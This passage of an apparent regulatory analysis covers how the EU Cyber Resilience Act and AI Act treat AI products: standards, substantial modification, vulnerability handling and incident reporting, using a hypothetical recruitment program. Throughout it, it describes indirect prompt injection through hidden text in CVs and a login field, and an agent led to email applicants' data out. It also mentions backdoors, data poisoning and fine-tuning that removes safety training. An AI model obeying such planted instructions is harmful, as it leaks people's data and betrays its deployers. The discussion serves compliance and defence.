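| CRA product standards | 30 October 2026 | End of January 2027 | Mostly drafts, 17 of them in ETSI's approval process |
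| prEN 18282 (AI Act cybersecurity) | 27 August 2025, to open for comment | End of 2026 | Draft, German comment period over |
| prEN 18229-1 (AI Act logging) | 12 February 2025, to open for comment | 30 May 2027 | Draft |

#### What prEN 18282 would test

CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), the May draft of prEN 18282, sets out measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control each of the five problems that Article 15 names, from data poisoning to model flaws. The provider first identifies what an attacker might target, where the system is weak and which threats are realistic. It then selects measures, tests them and documents the results. Separate clauses cover testing resistance to poisoning, adversarial and confidentiality testing, what the tester should assume the attacker knows, and acceptance criteria, all of which the recruitment company would otherwise have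 to work out alone.

Unlike Article 15, the draft mentions "indirect prompt injection", and its definition fits the white text in a CV exactly. However, the clause on threats to generative models is only about a page long, while data poisoning gets more than two. No heading mentions agents or their permissions, although Nannini and colleagues argued that any standard for tool-using systems would have to address them.

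The standard will not require providers to eliminate every risk, which CEN-CENELEC accept is impossible. A provider may replace a technique that is not "reasonably attainable" if it justifies the alternative in its documentation. This is sensible for a weakness like prompt injection, but it also gives a careless provider an excuse, and an authority would need to know the current research to judge the justification.

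### The gap between the two programmes

None of the 41 items in M/606 is specific to AI. The closest is the standard for smart-home virtual assistants, and a few others cover products that often contain AI, such as security cameras and talking toys. No item is specifically for language models, AI agents or ordinary programs that contain a model.

Even for a listed product, the AI may fall outside the specialised part of the standard. IBF Solutions describes an emerging approach to industrial firewalls in which the product standard covers the core function of monitoring and blocking traffic, while general requirements cover any extras. If a firewall manufacturer added a chatbot that explains alerts and changes settings on request, the chatbot would probably count as an extra. The general requirements were not written with prompt injection in mind, so the chatbot could get the least specific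 test even though it is the riskiest part of the firewall.

prEN 18282 has the opposite limit. It deals "exclusively" with AI-specific security and leaves passwords, servers and networks to other standards. For the recruitment program the two programmes could fit together quite well, with CRA standards for the software and prEN 18282 for the model. But the draft's annex on legal effect refers only to the AI Act. The maker of an email assistant that is not high-risk may use prEN 18282, since CEN-CENELEC allow this, but would gain no presumption of conformity under the CRA.

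#### The second request

The European Commission is preparing a second standardisation request under the CRA, for products outside the listed categories. It told the expert group in June that the request would allow a wider range of products to benefit from a presumption of conformity. One participant asked whether the request could be open-ended. That would suit AI, because nobody knows which products will be common in three years. The Commission does not appear to have issued the request by early December.

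Most AI software is outside the listed categories, so it is the obvious candidate for such a standard. Makers of these products can already assess themselves, so the benefit would be legal certainty rather than an easier procedure. The benefit would also depend on what the Commission asks for. A standard for "business applications" might cover the recruitment program without addressing poisoned data. The maker's presumption of conformity would then cover everything except poisoned data, which is the main danger.

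A better option would be to request a version of prEN 18282 that also supports the CRA. The working group that wrote the draft has already sorted the attacks and tests, and most of them do not depend on whether a system ranks job applicants or answers email. But the first request took 21 months to produce its first published standard. At that pace, a request issued in January 2027 would produce one in October 2028, ten months after the CRA's main duties begin to apply.

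### The British code and EN 304 223

Developers who want AI-specific guidance can already use a voluntary code. The UK government published its Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI in January 2025. ETSI developed it into a technical specification and then into a European Standard, EN 304 223, which it announced in January 2026. The code and the standard each contain 13 principles covering an AI system from design to disposal, and neither is limited to high-risk uses.

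Under them, developers should assess threats such as data poisoning, track their models, data and prompts, and test a system's security before release. A developer that wants to use a poorly documented model must be able to justify the choice and take measures against the added risk. Developers should also publish cryptographic hashes of the model files they share. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file, so the recruitment company could check that the model it downloaded is the one the developer released. It could not tell from the hash whether the released model already contained a backdoor.

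The code is clearer about agents than either EU law. If an AI system interacts with other systems, its permissions on those systems must be limited to what its functions require, and the developer must assess the risks of those permissions. A company that followed this rule would come close to building the restricted recruitment agent described earlier.

Following the code or EN 304 223 has no special legal effect under the CRA or the AI Act. The Commission did not request EN 304 223, and it has not been cited in the Official Journal, so following it gives no presumption of conformity. The name is misleading because "EN" only means that a European standards body has adopted the document, and the numbers of ETSI's CRA drafts also begin with EN 304. IBF Solutions does not expect the main parts of IEC 62443, a widely used series of industrial security standards, to be cited either.

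The standard can still be useful as evidence. Under the CRA, a manufacturer that does not apply harmonised standards is expected to list the other technical specifications it has applied. An authority would probably take a company more seriously if it had worked through a published standard than if it had invented its own checklist. But many of the 13 principles require an action without setting a performance level, so a company could follow them all and still not know whether 20 successful attacks out of 500 are too many.

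### A security product prepares for the CRA

A case study from Cyprus shows how a company can prepare without finished standards. *Preparing an AI-Augmented SIEM for the EU Cyber Resilience Act* (Koutidis, Kekatos and colleagues, 2026) describes a pilot at Clone Systems, a small security company. Its product, SEUXDR, is a security information and event management (SIEM) system, which collects logs from a customer's computers and raises alerts. A small language model reads the alerts and selects responses, which software on the customer's computers carries out. If the model is unavailable or selects a response that isn't on its approved list, fixed rules take over.

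Six engineers began the work in October 2025. They first decided which components belonged to the product, including the model but not the customer's operating systems, and registered each one. They then ran five scanning tools and gathered existing records, such as audit logs and penetration-test reports. Next, they linked each risk to a security measure, a company policy and a CRA requirement. Finally, they listed what was missing and generated reports for management.

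The team used three established methods for analysing threats to software. None of them covered unsafe actions by the model, gradual changes in its behaviour or manipulated prompts, so a company that relied only on these methods would have missed the risks specific to its AI product. The team took these threats from a separate catalogue of AI controls. OWASP and MITRE, which publish two of the three methods, also publish lists of attacks on AI, but the team did not use those lists.

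The team recorded 30 risks, 12 of them critical, and 65 security measures. Only four of the risks concerned AI, but 14 of the measures did, and only application security had as many. Koutidis and colleagues conclude that putting a language model in charge of responses adds unavoidable work, including a tested off switch, a plan for undoing the model's actions and records of human approval.

Most of the gaps were in the paperwork. The product often had the right protection, but nobody had approved the policy, filed the evidence or written down how quickly the team had to respond. A rehearsal of the CRA's reporting duty also went wrong for mundane reasons, such as the lack of a template for telling customers. The team fixed these problems within a week.

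These findings are useful, but the company assessed its own product with a compliance platform it helps to develop, and no outside auditor checked the result. The pilot also covered only 27 of the platform's 42 CRA objectives.

A more serious weakness is that the evidence given for the model shows how the company would limit the damage, not how easily somebody could fool the model. The five scanners look for ordinary software flaws. An attacker could type an instruction into the username field of a login page, and the failed login would put it in a log that the model reads. Koutidis and colleagues list prompt manipulation as a threat but do not report testing for such an attack. They also place this threat under the CRA's rule on minimising harm to other devices and networks, although the rule on protecting commands from manipulation fits it better. prEN 18282 would have pointed the team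 towards such a test, but SEUXDR is probably not a high-risk system, so the team would not have had to use the standard.

Koutidis and colleagues are also too optimistic about the assessment procedure. They plan for self-assessment of a SIEM system, which is in class I, and reserve outside assessment for class II and critical products. But manufacturers can self-assess a class I product only if they apply a suitable standard or one of the alternatives to it. ETSI has drafted a SIEM standard, and CENELEC is working on another for industrial systems. Unless the Commission cites a suitable one in time and Clone Systems applies it in full, the company will probably need a notified body.

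## When updating, retraining or fine-tuning creates a new product

A declaration of conformity covers a product as it was when the manufacturer signed. The recruitment company will probably patch its program within weeks, and it may retrain or replace the ranking model within a year. Under both laws, a changed product or system counts as new only after a "substantial modification", so a company does not have to repeat the conformity process after every change.

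### The two definitions

| | Cyber Resilience Act | AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Products | Every product in scope | High-risk systems |
| Effect on compliance | The change affects compliance with the security properties in Annex I Part I | The change affects compliance with the high-risk requirements, including data quality, human oversight and accuracy |
| Effect on purpose | The change alters the intended purpose that the manufacturer assessed | The change alters the intended purpose that the provider assessed |
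| Planned changes | Not in the definition, but a recital excludes risks that the manufacturer already considered | The definition excludes changes that the provider foresaw or planned in the initial conformity assessment |
| Result | New placing on the market and new conformity assessment | New conformity assessment |
| Change by somebody else | That person becomes the manufacturer if they make the modified product available on the market | That person becomes the provider, even if they only use the system themselves |

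In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the think tank CERRE, Schnurr (2026) points out that the two definitions have the same structure. He wants the concepts kept as close as possible so that companies do not have to assess the same change twice and get different results. Some different results are unavoidable, however, because the requirements behind the definitions differ. For example, retraining can make a ranking system less fair without making it less secure.

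The word "affects" is also vague. A new model that ranks CVs more accurately affects accuracy, but it would be odd to penalise the company for improving it. Schnurr suggests that official guidelines should focus on significant effects on performance, bias or robustness, perhaps with numerical thresholds. A workable reading is that a change affects compliance when the old test results no longer show that the system meets the requirement. This would still cover some improvements, because a model with better average accuracy can be worse for one group of applicants. In June 2026 the Commission's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on this.

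A company that needs a new assessment can reuse tests and documents for anything the change did not affect, according to the "Blue Guide", the Commission's general handbook on product law. The burden is moderate for the recruitment company, which assesses its own program. A manufacturer that needs a notified body has to go back to it, although the body should concentrate on the changed parts. Under the CRA, the manufacturer must also reconsider the support period, which does not automatically restart.

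The CRA's definition of substantial modification matters most for products that went on the market before 11 December 2027, because such a modification after that date brings them under the main requirements. In the March draft, the European Commission expected the whole modified product to comply, but the Cybersecurity Coalition reports that the final guidance requires only the substantially modified part to do so. If the recruitment company first sold its program in 2026 and replaces the model in 2028, it would have to make the ranking function comply, but perhaps not the rest of the installed program.

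### Changes planned in advance

The AI Act gives providers a good reason to plan changes in advance. Under Article 43(4), changes to a system that keeps learning after sale are not substantial modifications if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and described them in the technical documentation. For other planned changes, such as yearly retraining, providers can rely on the definition of substantial modification, which excludes changes planned in the initial assessment. In both cases, the system must stay within the limits the provider assessed.

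The recruitment company could write a retraining plan that specifies where new CVs will come from, the lowest acceptable accuracy and the largest acceptable difference in shortlisting rates between men and women. The plan could also limit how many of the attacks may succeed when the company hides instructions in its 500 test CVs. The company could then release a retrained model that meets all these limits as an ordinary update.

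Manufacturers can also plan ahead for updates under the CRA. In one of the draft's examples, a messaging app starts with one-to-one chats and later adds group chats. The update is not a substantial modification because the manufacturer covered group chats and their risks in its original assessment.

Schnurr describes the breadth of the initial assessment as a strategic choice for the provider. A broad assessment takes more work at the start but saves work later. Its scope must have some limit, because a company that reserves the right to use "any future language model" has not assessed anything. The company could instead commit to a set of tests that every replacement must pass. It is unclear whether an authority would accept this for a model that did not exist at the time of the assessment.

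### When somebody else changes the product

Schnurr gives the example of a retailer that buys a system for ranking job applicants. Its HR department starts using it to evaluate employees for promotion, feeds it attendance records and performance reviews, and adds a function that assesses applicants from video recordings. If the original provider did not anticipate these changes, they probably amount to a substantial modification. The retailer then becomes the provider of the changed system under Article 25 of the AI Act. The original provider is no longer the provider of that system but must normally cooperate and hand over information.

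The retailer would not become a manufacturer under the CRA. Article 22 transfers that role only to someone who substantially modifies a product and also makes it available on the market (European Union, 2024), and the retailer has kept the program for itself. This is consistent with the CRA's treatment of in-house software, but it means that no manufacturer has CRA duties for the video function, even if the function gives attackers a way into the HR system.

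A consultancy that modifies the recruitment program and sells its version to hospitals, however, has a manufacturer's duties for the part it changed, or for the entire product if the change affects the cybersecurity of the whole. According to Addleshaw Goddard, the final guidance limits the conformity assessment in the same way, and the original manufacturer remains responsible for the rest, so one program can have two manufacturers.

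A program like this is easy to divide when the consultancy adds a calendar plug-in, but harder when it retrains the model. If the model can only return a score, the consultancy has a good case for limited responsibility. If the model can also open files and send messages, a change to its behaviour can endanger everything it can access, so the consultancy should expect to be held responsible for the whole program.

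The guidance distinguishes modification from integration. A company that assembles components into a new product and sells it under its own name is the manufacturer of the whole product, even if it bought or adapted the components. The recruitment company did this, so it cannot limit its responsibility to the fine-tuning. The consultancy, by contrast, started from a finished program already on the market.

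### Five changes to the recruitment program

The table assumes that the recruitment company makes each change itself and did not plan for it.

| Change | Substantial under the CRA? | Substantial under the AI Act? |
|---|---|---|
| Patch for a flaw in the PDF reader | No | No |
| Ranking model from a different developer | Probably | Almost certainly |
| Fine-tuning on another year of CVs | Probably not | Depends on accuracy and bias |
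| System prompt rewritten to rank staff for promotion | Unclear | Yes |
| Access to email | Yes | Yes |

#### A security patch

Most patches only reduce risk, and the Commission does not treat them as substantial modifications. But Addleshaw Goddard reports that under the final guidance a security update may count as one if it brings new or increased risks that the original assessment did not foresee. For example, it might materially alter data flows or add an interface that outsiders can reach. Suppose the company fixes its PDF reader by sending every CV to an outside conversion service. This removes the old flaw, but applicants' data now goes to another company, whose service could itself be attacked. The company would be wiser to release a small fix first and redesign the PDF reader after a proper assessment.

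A patch can also be a substantial modification under the AI Act but not under the CRA. To block hidden instructions, the company might filter out all white text from CVs. Some applicants use templates with white headings on a dark background, and the filter would delete their job titles. The program would be more secure, but it would rank those applicants less accurately.

#### A different underlying model

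Under the draft guidance, manufacturers should consider whether an update creates new routes for threats, enables new attacks, makes known attacks more likely, or makes their effects worse. A model from a different developer might contain a backdoor or be easier to fool with hidden instructions. The company cannot assume that its old test results still hold, and the same applies to its accuracy and bias figures under the AI Act.

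The laws may diverge further if the program uses a model hosted by an independent supplier. The law firm CMS warns that a supplier's update can alter a product's security assumptions overnight. Under the CRA, the hosted service is not part of the product, so the update arguably does not change the product, although the manufacturer must keep its risk assessment up to date. Under the AI Act, the model is part of what makes the program an AI system, and a new version can change the rankings as much as a new model on the company's own server would.

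#### Fine-tuning on new data

If the new CVs come from the same sources and go through the same checks, an attacker gains no new opportunity. But if the company began to train on CVs straight from applicants, without a recruiter looking at them first, anyone could submit poisoned data.

Schnurr discusses a company that uses an AI system and retrains it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts the system's performance between demographic groups. He leaves open whether this is a substantial modification. A shift within the limits the provider assessed should not count as one, but the company cannot know the size of the shift until it has tested the retrained model.

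#### A new system prompt

A system prompt is the standing instruction that a program gives its model with every request. Rewriting it takes minutes and changes neither code nor weights, but it can turn a tool that ranks job applicants into one that ranks staff for promotion. The AI Act lists recruitment and promotion decisions as separate high-risk uses, and Schnurr considers a shift from one listed use to another substantial. The CRA also treats a change of intended purpose as substantial, but in the draft the Commission looked at the purpose of the product "as a whole". On that view, the purpose may not have changed enough to count, because the tool still ranks people from documents, though staff records are more sensitive than CVs.

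Many programs let customers edit such instructions. OSADL, an association for open-source software in industry, takes the view in *How do product modifications affect the applicability of the CRA?* (2026) that customising a standard product is typically not a modification under the CRA. This is reasonable for an employer that tells the program to prefer applicants with retail experience. The same view is harder to defend under the AI Act. Schnurr notes that an employer can shift a system's risk profile by adjusting scoring weights in the vendor's own settings menu.

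A tiny edit can also affect security. If the company deletes the sentence that tells the model to ignore instructions inside CVs, the program's purpose stays the same, but attacks may succeed more often. In a similar example from the Commission's draft, adding a "remember me" button is a substantial modification because it stores login tokens that a thief could steal, a risk the manufacturer had not considered.

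#### Access to email

Email access turns a program that ranks applicants into an agent that can contact them, and a hidden instruction could make it leak their data. The Commission's closest example is a dashboard that at first only displays data from machines and later can control them. The program might also fail the AI Act's human oversight requirement if it can send rejections before a person has read them.

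The company could avoid this result by building and assessing the email function from the start and leaving it switched off. The draft accepts this approach for a production monitoring system where the manufacturer later enables automated controls, together with safeguards it has already assessed.

Schutzwerk recommends a short review before every release to identify changes in interfaces, data flows, privileges and dependencies. An AI company could cover most of both laws by adding accuracy and bias tests to the same review.

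### Whether fine-tuning is a strong indicator

CMS calls fine-tuning a "strong indicator" of substantial modification under the CRA, but does not explain why. The claim has some merit, because fine-tuning can change a model's answers to almost any input, and nobody can read the new weights to see what changed. Even harmless training data can weaken safeguards the model learned earlier.

The guidance does not support a presumption, however. Whether a modification is substantial depends on its effect, and Schutzwerk notes that neither the version number nor the amount of changed code is decisive. The yearly retraining described above, which uses fine-tuning, may add no security risk, while adding the "remember me" button is a substantial modification even though it involves no AI.

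The claim also matters to fewer companies than it might seem. A company that builds a fine-tuned model into its own new product is already the manufacturer of the whole product, as CMS explains, so whether the fine-tuning was substantial makes no difference for the first release. And if bare model weights are not software, someone who fine-tunes and republishes them may not have modified a regulated product at all.

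CMS's argument is stronger when an outsider fine-tunes a finished product, because the outsider usually has not seen the manufacturer's risk assessment and will struggle to show that it covered the change. For everyone else, fine-tuning is a good reason to repeat the security tests, and the results are much better evidence of whether there is a new product than the fine-tuning itself.

### When a modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model

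Under the AI Act, the recruitment company is the provider of its high-risk system. Fine-tuning might also make it the provider of a general-purpose model, with the duties that come with that role.

The Commission's July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models set an indicative threshold for when someone who modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model. The modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. If the modifier can neither find out nor estimate the original figure, the threshold is a third of 10²³ operations, or a third of 10²⁵ if the original is a model with "systemic risk", the Act's most capable class.

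Suppose the recruitment company's model has 8 billion parameters and its developer trained it on 15 trillion tokens (pieces of words). Training takes roughly six operations per parameter per token, which gives about 7 × 10²³ operations and a threshold of about 2.4 × 10²³. Fine-tuning the whole model once on 200,000 CVs of 1,000 tokens each takes about 10¹⁹ operations. The company would need about 25,000 times as much training to reach the threshold.

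Very few companies that adapt a model will therefore become its provider. Those that do generally have duties only for their modification, such as documenting the new training data, unless the model has systemic risk. The compute threshold is convenient because a company can calculate it in advance, but it doesn't measure how much a modification changes the model's behaviour. Fine-tuning on a few hundred well-chosen examples can remove much of a model's safety training at almost no cost. The CRA has no such threshold, so a company can become a product's manufacturer through a modification that uses little compute.

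### Agents whose behaviour drifts

An AI agent can change without anyone releasing an update. Nannini and colleagues point out that agents can accumulate memories and adjust to feedback while they work. The recruitment agent might keep notes on which applicants each manager chose to interview. After six months, those notes could lead it to avoid applicants with career breaks, even though the company has not changed the code, weights or system prompt.

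Nannini and colleagues conclude that high-risk agents with "untraceable behavioral drift" cannot currently satisfy the essential requirements of the AI Act. They say the difficulty is distinguishing adaptive behaviour that the provider anticipated from a substantial modification. Article 12 supports their conclusion, because it requires logs that help to identify situations that may result in a substantial modification. A provider that cannot trace how its agent has changed can hardly meet that requirement or show that the agent it assessed is still the one in use.

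Schnurr accepts that, under the rule on planned changes, performance changes from user interactions may not count as a substantial modification if the provider anticipated and assessed them. But the changes must stay within the assessed limits, and someone has to check that they do.

A provider could argue that it can check the results without tracing every cause. Each week the recruitment company could run the agent, with its current memory, on the same set of CVs. If accuracy fell or the gap between groups of applicants grew too wide, it would restore an earlier version of the memory. This is a decent answer, though a fixed set of CVs could miss a bias that appears only with one manager's vacancies. Nannini and colleagues' conclusion is convincing for agents whose memory the provider cannot inspect or reset, but much weaker for agents with saved versions, complete logs and regular tests.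 In practice, it therefore limits how providers can design agents more than it rules agents out.

Drift is harder to catch when it starts in another company's system. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system estimates patients' risk before surgery and another uses that estimate to decide when to alert ward staff. The provider of the risk estimator recalibrates it under a plan declared in advance, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The alert system now receives scores that follow a different pattern from those its provider tested it with, and its warnings may get worse. This may not count as a substantial modification of either system, in which case neither provider has to do a new conformity assessment.

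## Handling vulnerabilities and reporting incidents after sale

A recruitment program can become less secure without being changed if somebody finds a new way to attack it. The CRA therefore requires manufacturers to handle vulnerabilities for as long as they support the product, and to report exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents to the authorities. The reporting duty already applies, but the duty to handle vulnerabilities starts in December 2027. The AI Act has separate rules for reporting incidents, with different triggers, deadlines and recipients.

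### What a manufacturer owes during the support period

Part II of the CRA's Annex I requires the manufacturer to:

- record the product's vulnerabilities and components, including in a software bill of materials (SBOM), a machine-readable list of at least the top-level components
- remedy vulnerabilities without delay, in relation to the risk they pose
- test and review the product's security regularly
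- publish information about the flaws it has fixed
- have a policy on coordinated vulnerability disclosure, under which people who find a flaw normally tell the manufacturer first and publish after it has had time to respond
- provide a contact address for such reports
- distribute security updates securely, promptly and normally free of charge, with advice for users.

Users must also have a contact point that does not limit them to automated tools, so an AI company cannot require them to report flaws in its chatbot through the chatbot itself.

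The support period must reflect how long people are likely to use the product. It must last at least five years unless the expected use is shorter, as in the European Commission's example of a contact-tracing app for a pandemic. The Commission also accepts a shorter period for some software that can "by nature" only be sold by subscription and stops working when the subscription ends. The recruitment program might qualify, because it needs a ranking server that the company pays to run. A company could not justify a shorter period just by adding a monthly fee to a program that would run without one.

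Buyers must be able to see the month and year in which support ends. Each security update must stay available for at least ten years after its release, or for the rest of the support period if that is longer.

Over five years, the developer of the open-weight model will probably release several successors and stop working on the version inside the recruitment program. The company would still have to deal with flaws in the old model, if necessary by replacing it. Replacing it could be a substantial modification, so fixing one flaw could lead to a new conformity assessment.

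A manufacturer that has released substantially modified versions of its software may fix vulnerabilities only in the latest one, provided that users of older versions can upgrade without paying for the new version or for changes to their hardware or software. This condition is easy to meet when the model runs on the company's server, but harder when it runs on the customer's laptop, because a newer model may need more memory than the laptop has. If it does, the manufacturer has to keep fixing the old version until its support period ends.

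### When the flaw lies in what a model has learned

Unlike most ordinary bugs, a flaw in a model's learned behaviour does not come from faulty code that a programmer can find and change. Suppose a researcher tells the recruitment company that its model follows any hidden instruction that looks like a note from the head of human resources. The company could train the model on such notes until it ignores them. But the training might not work against a reworded note, and it would alter weights that also determine how the model ranks ordinary CVs.

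The European Commission's explanations of vulnerability handling could accommodate this problem, although its FAQs on the subject don't discuss AI models. Manufacturers don't have to patch every vulnerability. Depending on the risk, they may instead publish a workaround, update the manual or explain how to disable a feature. If attackers can run their own code on a smart-home hub over the internet, the manufacturer may have to provide a patch immediately. If an attacker would have to break a seal on an office printer and solder wires to its circuit board, documenting the flaw and advising users may be enough.

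The forged note is closer to the smart-home hub, because anyone can submit a CV. If the program can also send email, the company might respond in this order:

1. It switches off the email function the same day, or requires a person to approve each message.
2. Within a few days, it adds a filter that removes hidden text before the model reads a CV.
3. Over the following weeks, it retrains the model and repeats its security, accuracy and bias tests.

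The first two measures are ordinary software, which the company can test much more reliably than the model. The CRA may require nothing more, because the Commission accepts mitigation as a remedy. A manufacturer can therefore comply without removing the weakness from the model, as long as the remaining risk is low enough, but it will have to address the problem again whenever attackers get around the filter.

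#### Security updates that change the product's behaviour

Manufacturers must deliver security updates separately from new functions where technically feasible, so that customers can get a fix without accepting new features. The Commission makes an exception for a PDF reader whose fix requires a stricter file parser, even though the reader will then reject some files it used to open. A retrained model is an even clearer exception, since the same weights contain both the fix and any change in the rankings. The company can release the filter separately, however, and should not hold it back until the new model is ready.

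Fixing a model quickly can also be unfair to applicants. If the company replaces the ranking model on its server, people who apply on Monday may face a different standard from those who applied for the same job on Friday. The company could apply the filter to everyone at once and use the new model only for new vacancies.

#### Publishing a flaw that other products share

Once a security update is available, the manufacturer must publish a description of the flaw, its severity and its effects. In justified cases it may wait until users have had a chance to install the update. This exception suits ordinary software better than AI. The forged note may also work on other companies' products that use the same model, leaving their customers exposed after the recruitment company's customers are safe. The CRA doesn't require the company to publish a working exploit, so it can reduce the danger by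 describing the kind of attack without giving the exact wording.

#### Flaws that the manufacturer cannot remedy

If a vulnerability creates a very significant risk and there is no adequate remedy, the manufacturer may have to withdraw or recall the product. The Commission expects this to be exceptional and more likely for hardware. It could happen with a household robot that unlocks the front door when its vision model mistakes a printed pattern for its owner's face, if the robot's chip is too small to run a better model. The manufacturer could avoid a recall by disabling the unlocking function, if the robot remained useful without it.

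### The reporting duties under both laws

| Event | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient | In force in early December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRA: actively exploited vulnerability | Reliable evidence that a malicious actor has exploited a flaw in the product | Early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware, notification within 72 hours, final report within 14 days of a fix or mitigation becoming available | National computer security incident response team (CSIRT) and ENISA, through one platform | Yes, since 11 September 2026, including for older products |
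| CRA: severe incident | An incident that harms, or could harm, the product's ability to protect important data or functions, or that has put or could put malicious code into the product or a user's systems | Early warning within 24 hours, notification within 72 hours, final report within one month of the notification | The same | Yes, since 11 September 2026, including for older products |
| AI Act: serious incident with a high-risk system | Death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment | Immediately after the provider establishes a likely causal link, and within 15 days of awareness at the latest; 10 days for a death; 2 days for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | Market surveillance authority where the incident happened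 | Not in practice: from 2 December 2027 for listed uses and 2 August 2028 for regulated products |
| AI Act: serious incident with a general-purpose model that poses systemic risk | The same kinds of harm | Without undue delay | The Commission's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Yes, since 2 August 2025 |

CRA reports concern security, while AI Act reports concern harm. The AI Act may require a report if a flaw in the ranking model leads it to reject older applicants unlawfully, even without an attacker. The CRA may require one if an attacker breaks into the ranking server, even if the company stops them before they copy anything and nobody suffers harm.

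#### What starts the CRA's clock

Ruohonen and Timmers (2024), in *Vulnerability Coordination Under the Cyber Resilience Act*, single out mandatory reporting of actively exploited vulnerabilities as one of the CRA's new requirements. Finding a vulnerability, however serious, does not trigger this duty. If a well-meaning researcher or the company's own testers discover the forged note, and there is no evidence that anyone has used it maliciously, reporting is voluntary.

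The deadlines start when the manufacturer becomes "aware". Addleshaw Goddard explains that, under the Commission's July guidance, this happens when an initial assessment gives the manufacturer a reasonable degree of certainty. A customer complaint or news story can therefore lead to a report within days. The reporting platform does not yet record when a manufacturer became aware of an exploited vulnerability, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *On 27 July 2026, the Commission Published Its First Official Guidance* (2026), so manufacturers need their own records to prove they met the deadline.

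Neither the CRA's definition nor the Commission's explanations settle what counts as one vulnerability in a language model. In ordinary software, a single faulty function is usually one vulnerability, however many people exploit it. With a language model, attackers can word a hidden instruction in thousands of ways, and the company cannot point to one shared fault in the weights. It would make no sense to report each wording separately, or to let one report in 2026 cover every prompt injection until 2031. As a practical test, the company needs no new report if its existing defences stop the new attack, but it should report the attack as a new vulnerability if an attacker gets through and it needs a new defence.

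#### Products sold before December 2027

Article 69 of the CRA applies the reporting duties to older products. Addleshaw Goddard points out that these duties continue after the support period ends. Manufacturers need not report exploitation they knew about before 11 September 2026.

The duties to fix vulnerabilities generally do not cover these older products. For now, the CRA therefore requires the recruitment company to report that attackers are exploiting its program, but does not require it to fix the program. The company must also tell affected users about the problem and, where necessary, what they can do about it. The Commission acknowledges that some manufacturers can no longer investigate old software, for example because the staff who understood it have left. An AI company could be in the same position if it no longer has the data or code it used to train an old model.

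#### Who receives the CRA report

The manufacturer submits its report through ENISA's platform to the CSIRT of the country where it mainly takes decisions about its products' cybersecurity. ENISA normally gets access at the same time. A company with no main establishment in the EU uses the country of its authorised representative, importer, distributor or largest group of users, taking the first of these that it has. A non-EU developer that offers its AI app only as a direct download may therefore have to work out where most of its EU users are.

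The CSIRT normally forwards the report to its counterparts in other countries where the product is available. In exceptional cases it may delay this on security grounds, for instance because the manufacturer has marked the information as sensitive. Such a delay could matter more for AI than for most software, because one leaked instruction might work against many products that use the same model.

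#### The AI Act's two incident duties

Article 73 of the AI Act, the reporting rule that covers only high-risk systems, is in a part of the Act that the Omnibus did not postpone and that has applied since 2 August 2026. But the Omnibus did postpone the rules that make a system high-risk, so providers appear to have nothing to report under Article 73 until those rules apply.

Even then, Article 73, like the Act's other high-risk rules, will generally not apply to systems that were already on the market. The CRA's reporting duties, by contrast, apply to old products first.

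Article 73 of the AI Act requires the provider of a system for a listed use to report only breaches of fundamental-rights rules if another EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on that provider. It is uncertain whether the CRA's reporting duties are equivalent, since they concern security rather than harm.

The reporting duty for general-purpose models applies only to providers of the most capable ones, which the AI Act classes as posing systemic risk. The Act sets no fixed deadline, but the voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice does: two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach such as the theft of model weights, ten for a death and fifteen for other serious harm. The small model in the recruitment program is far below the systemic-risk class, so its developer does not have this duty.

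### A data leak through a CV

Suppose the recruitment company sells a version of its program that can send email. The company makes its security decisions in Vienna, and one of its customers is an employer in Dublin. In January 2027 an applicant submits a CV with a hidden instruction to email other applicants' details to an outside address, and the program does so.

| Time | Event | Report due |
|---|---|---|
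| Monday 11 January, 9:00 | The employer notices the email and tells the company that 300 applicants' details have leaked | |
| Monday 11 January, 15:00 | The company finds the hidden instruction and reproduces the attack, so it is now "aware" | |
| Tuesday 12 January, 15:00 | | CRA early warning |
| Wednesday 13 January | The company switches off the email function for all customers | |
| Thursday 14 January, 9:00 | | The employer's data-breach report under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) |
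| Thursday 14 January, 15:00 | The company submits its CRA notification | CRA notification |
| 27 January | | CRA final report on the exploited vulnerability |
| 14 February | | CRA final report on the severe incident |
| March | The company releases a retrained model | |

The attack is reportable under the CRA in two ways, because a malicious actor has exploited a weakness in the product and the product has failed to protect the confidentiality of important data. Under Article 14, later reports do not have to repeat information the company has already provided. The early warning can be short, because the company mainly has to identify the event, state whether it suspects a malicious act, and list the countries where the program is available.

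The company must submit its final report on the vulnerability within 14 days of a "corrective or mitigating measure" becoming available. Switching off the email function is a mitigating measure, so the report will be due well before the company has retrained the model. It will therefore describe how the company contained the attack, but the model may still follow hidden instructions at that point.

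The company must also inform the affected employer and should probably warn its other customers, since the attacker may have sent them the same CV. If the company takes too long, the CSIRT may inform them itself.

Other laws require more reports. The employer decides why and how to use the applicants' data, so it must normally notify the data protection authority within 72 hours. The company must tell the employer about any breach on its server without undue delay. If the employer is a bank and classifies the leak as a major incident, financial-sector rules require it to report within four hours of that decision and no later than 24 hours after becoming aware of the leak. Either company may also have to report under NIS 2 if that law covers it and the incident is significant.

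#### The same attack a year later

In January 2027 the AI Act does not require the recruitment company to report the leak, but in January 2028 it might, if the company first sold this version after 2 December 2027. The leak would also have to involve a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. Data protection is a fundamental right, but a successful attack alone does not prove that someone broke the GDPR. The case for reporting would be stronger if the company had given the model access to far more data than it needed.

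The company would then have at most 15 days to report to the Irish market surveillance authority, because the incident happened in Ireland. Its CRA report would go to the Austrian CSIRT instead. The employer would also have duties under the AI Act, including immediately telling the provider about any serious incident.

#### What falls under neither law

Neither the Cyber Resilience Act nor the AI Act requires anyone to tell the 300 applicants that their data has leaked. The CRA requires the manufacturer to inform "users", but these are its customers, not the people whose CVs those customers upload. Applicants have to rely on the GDPR, which requires the employer to tell them if the leak is likely to create a high risk for them.

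If a filter had removed the hidden instruction before the model read it, neither law would require a report. The company could still report the near miss voluntarily, which would help the authorities warn others before an attack succeeds.

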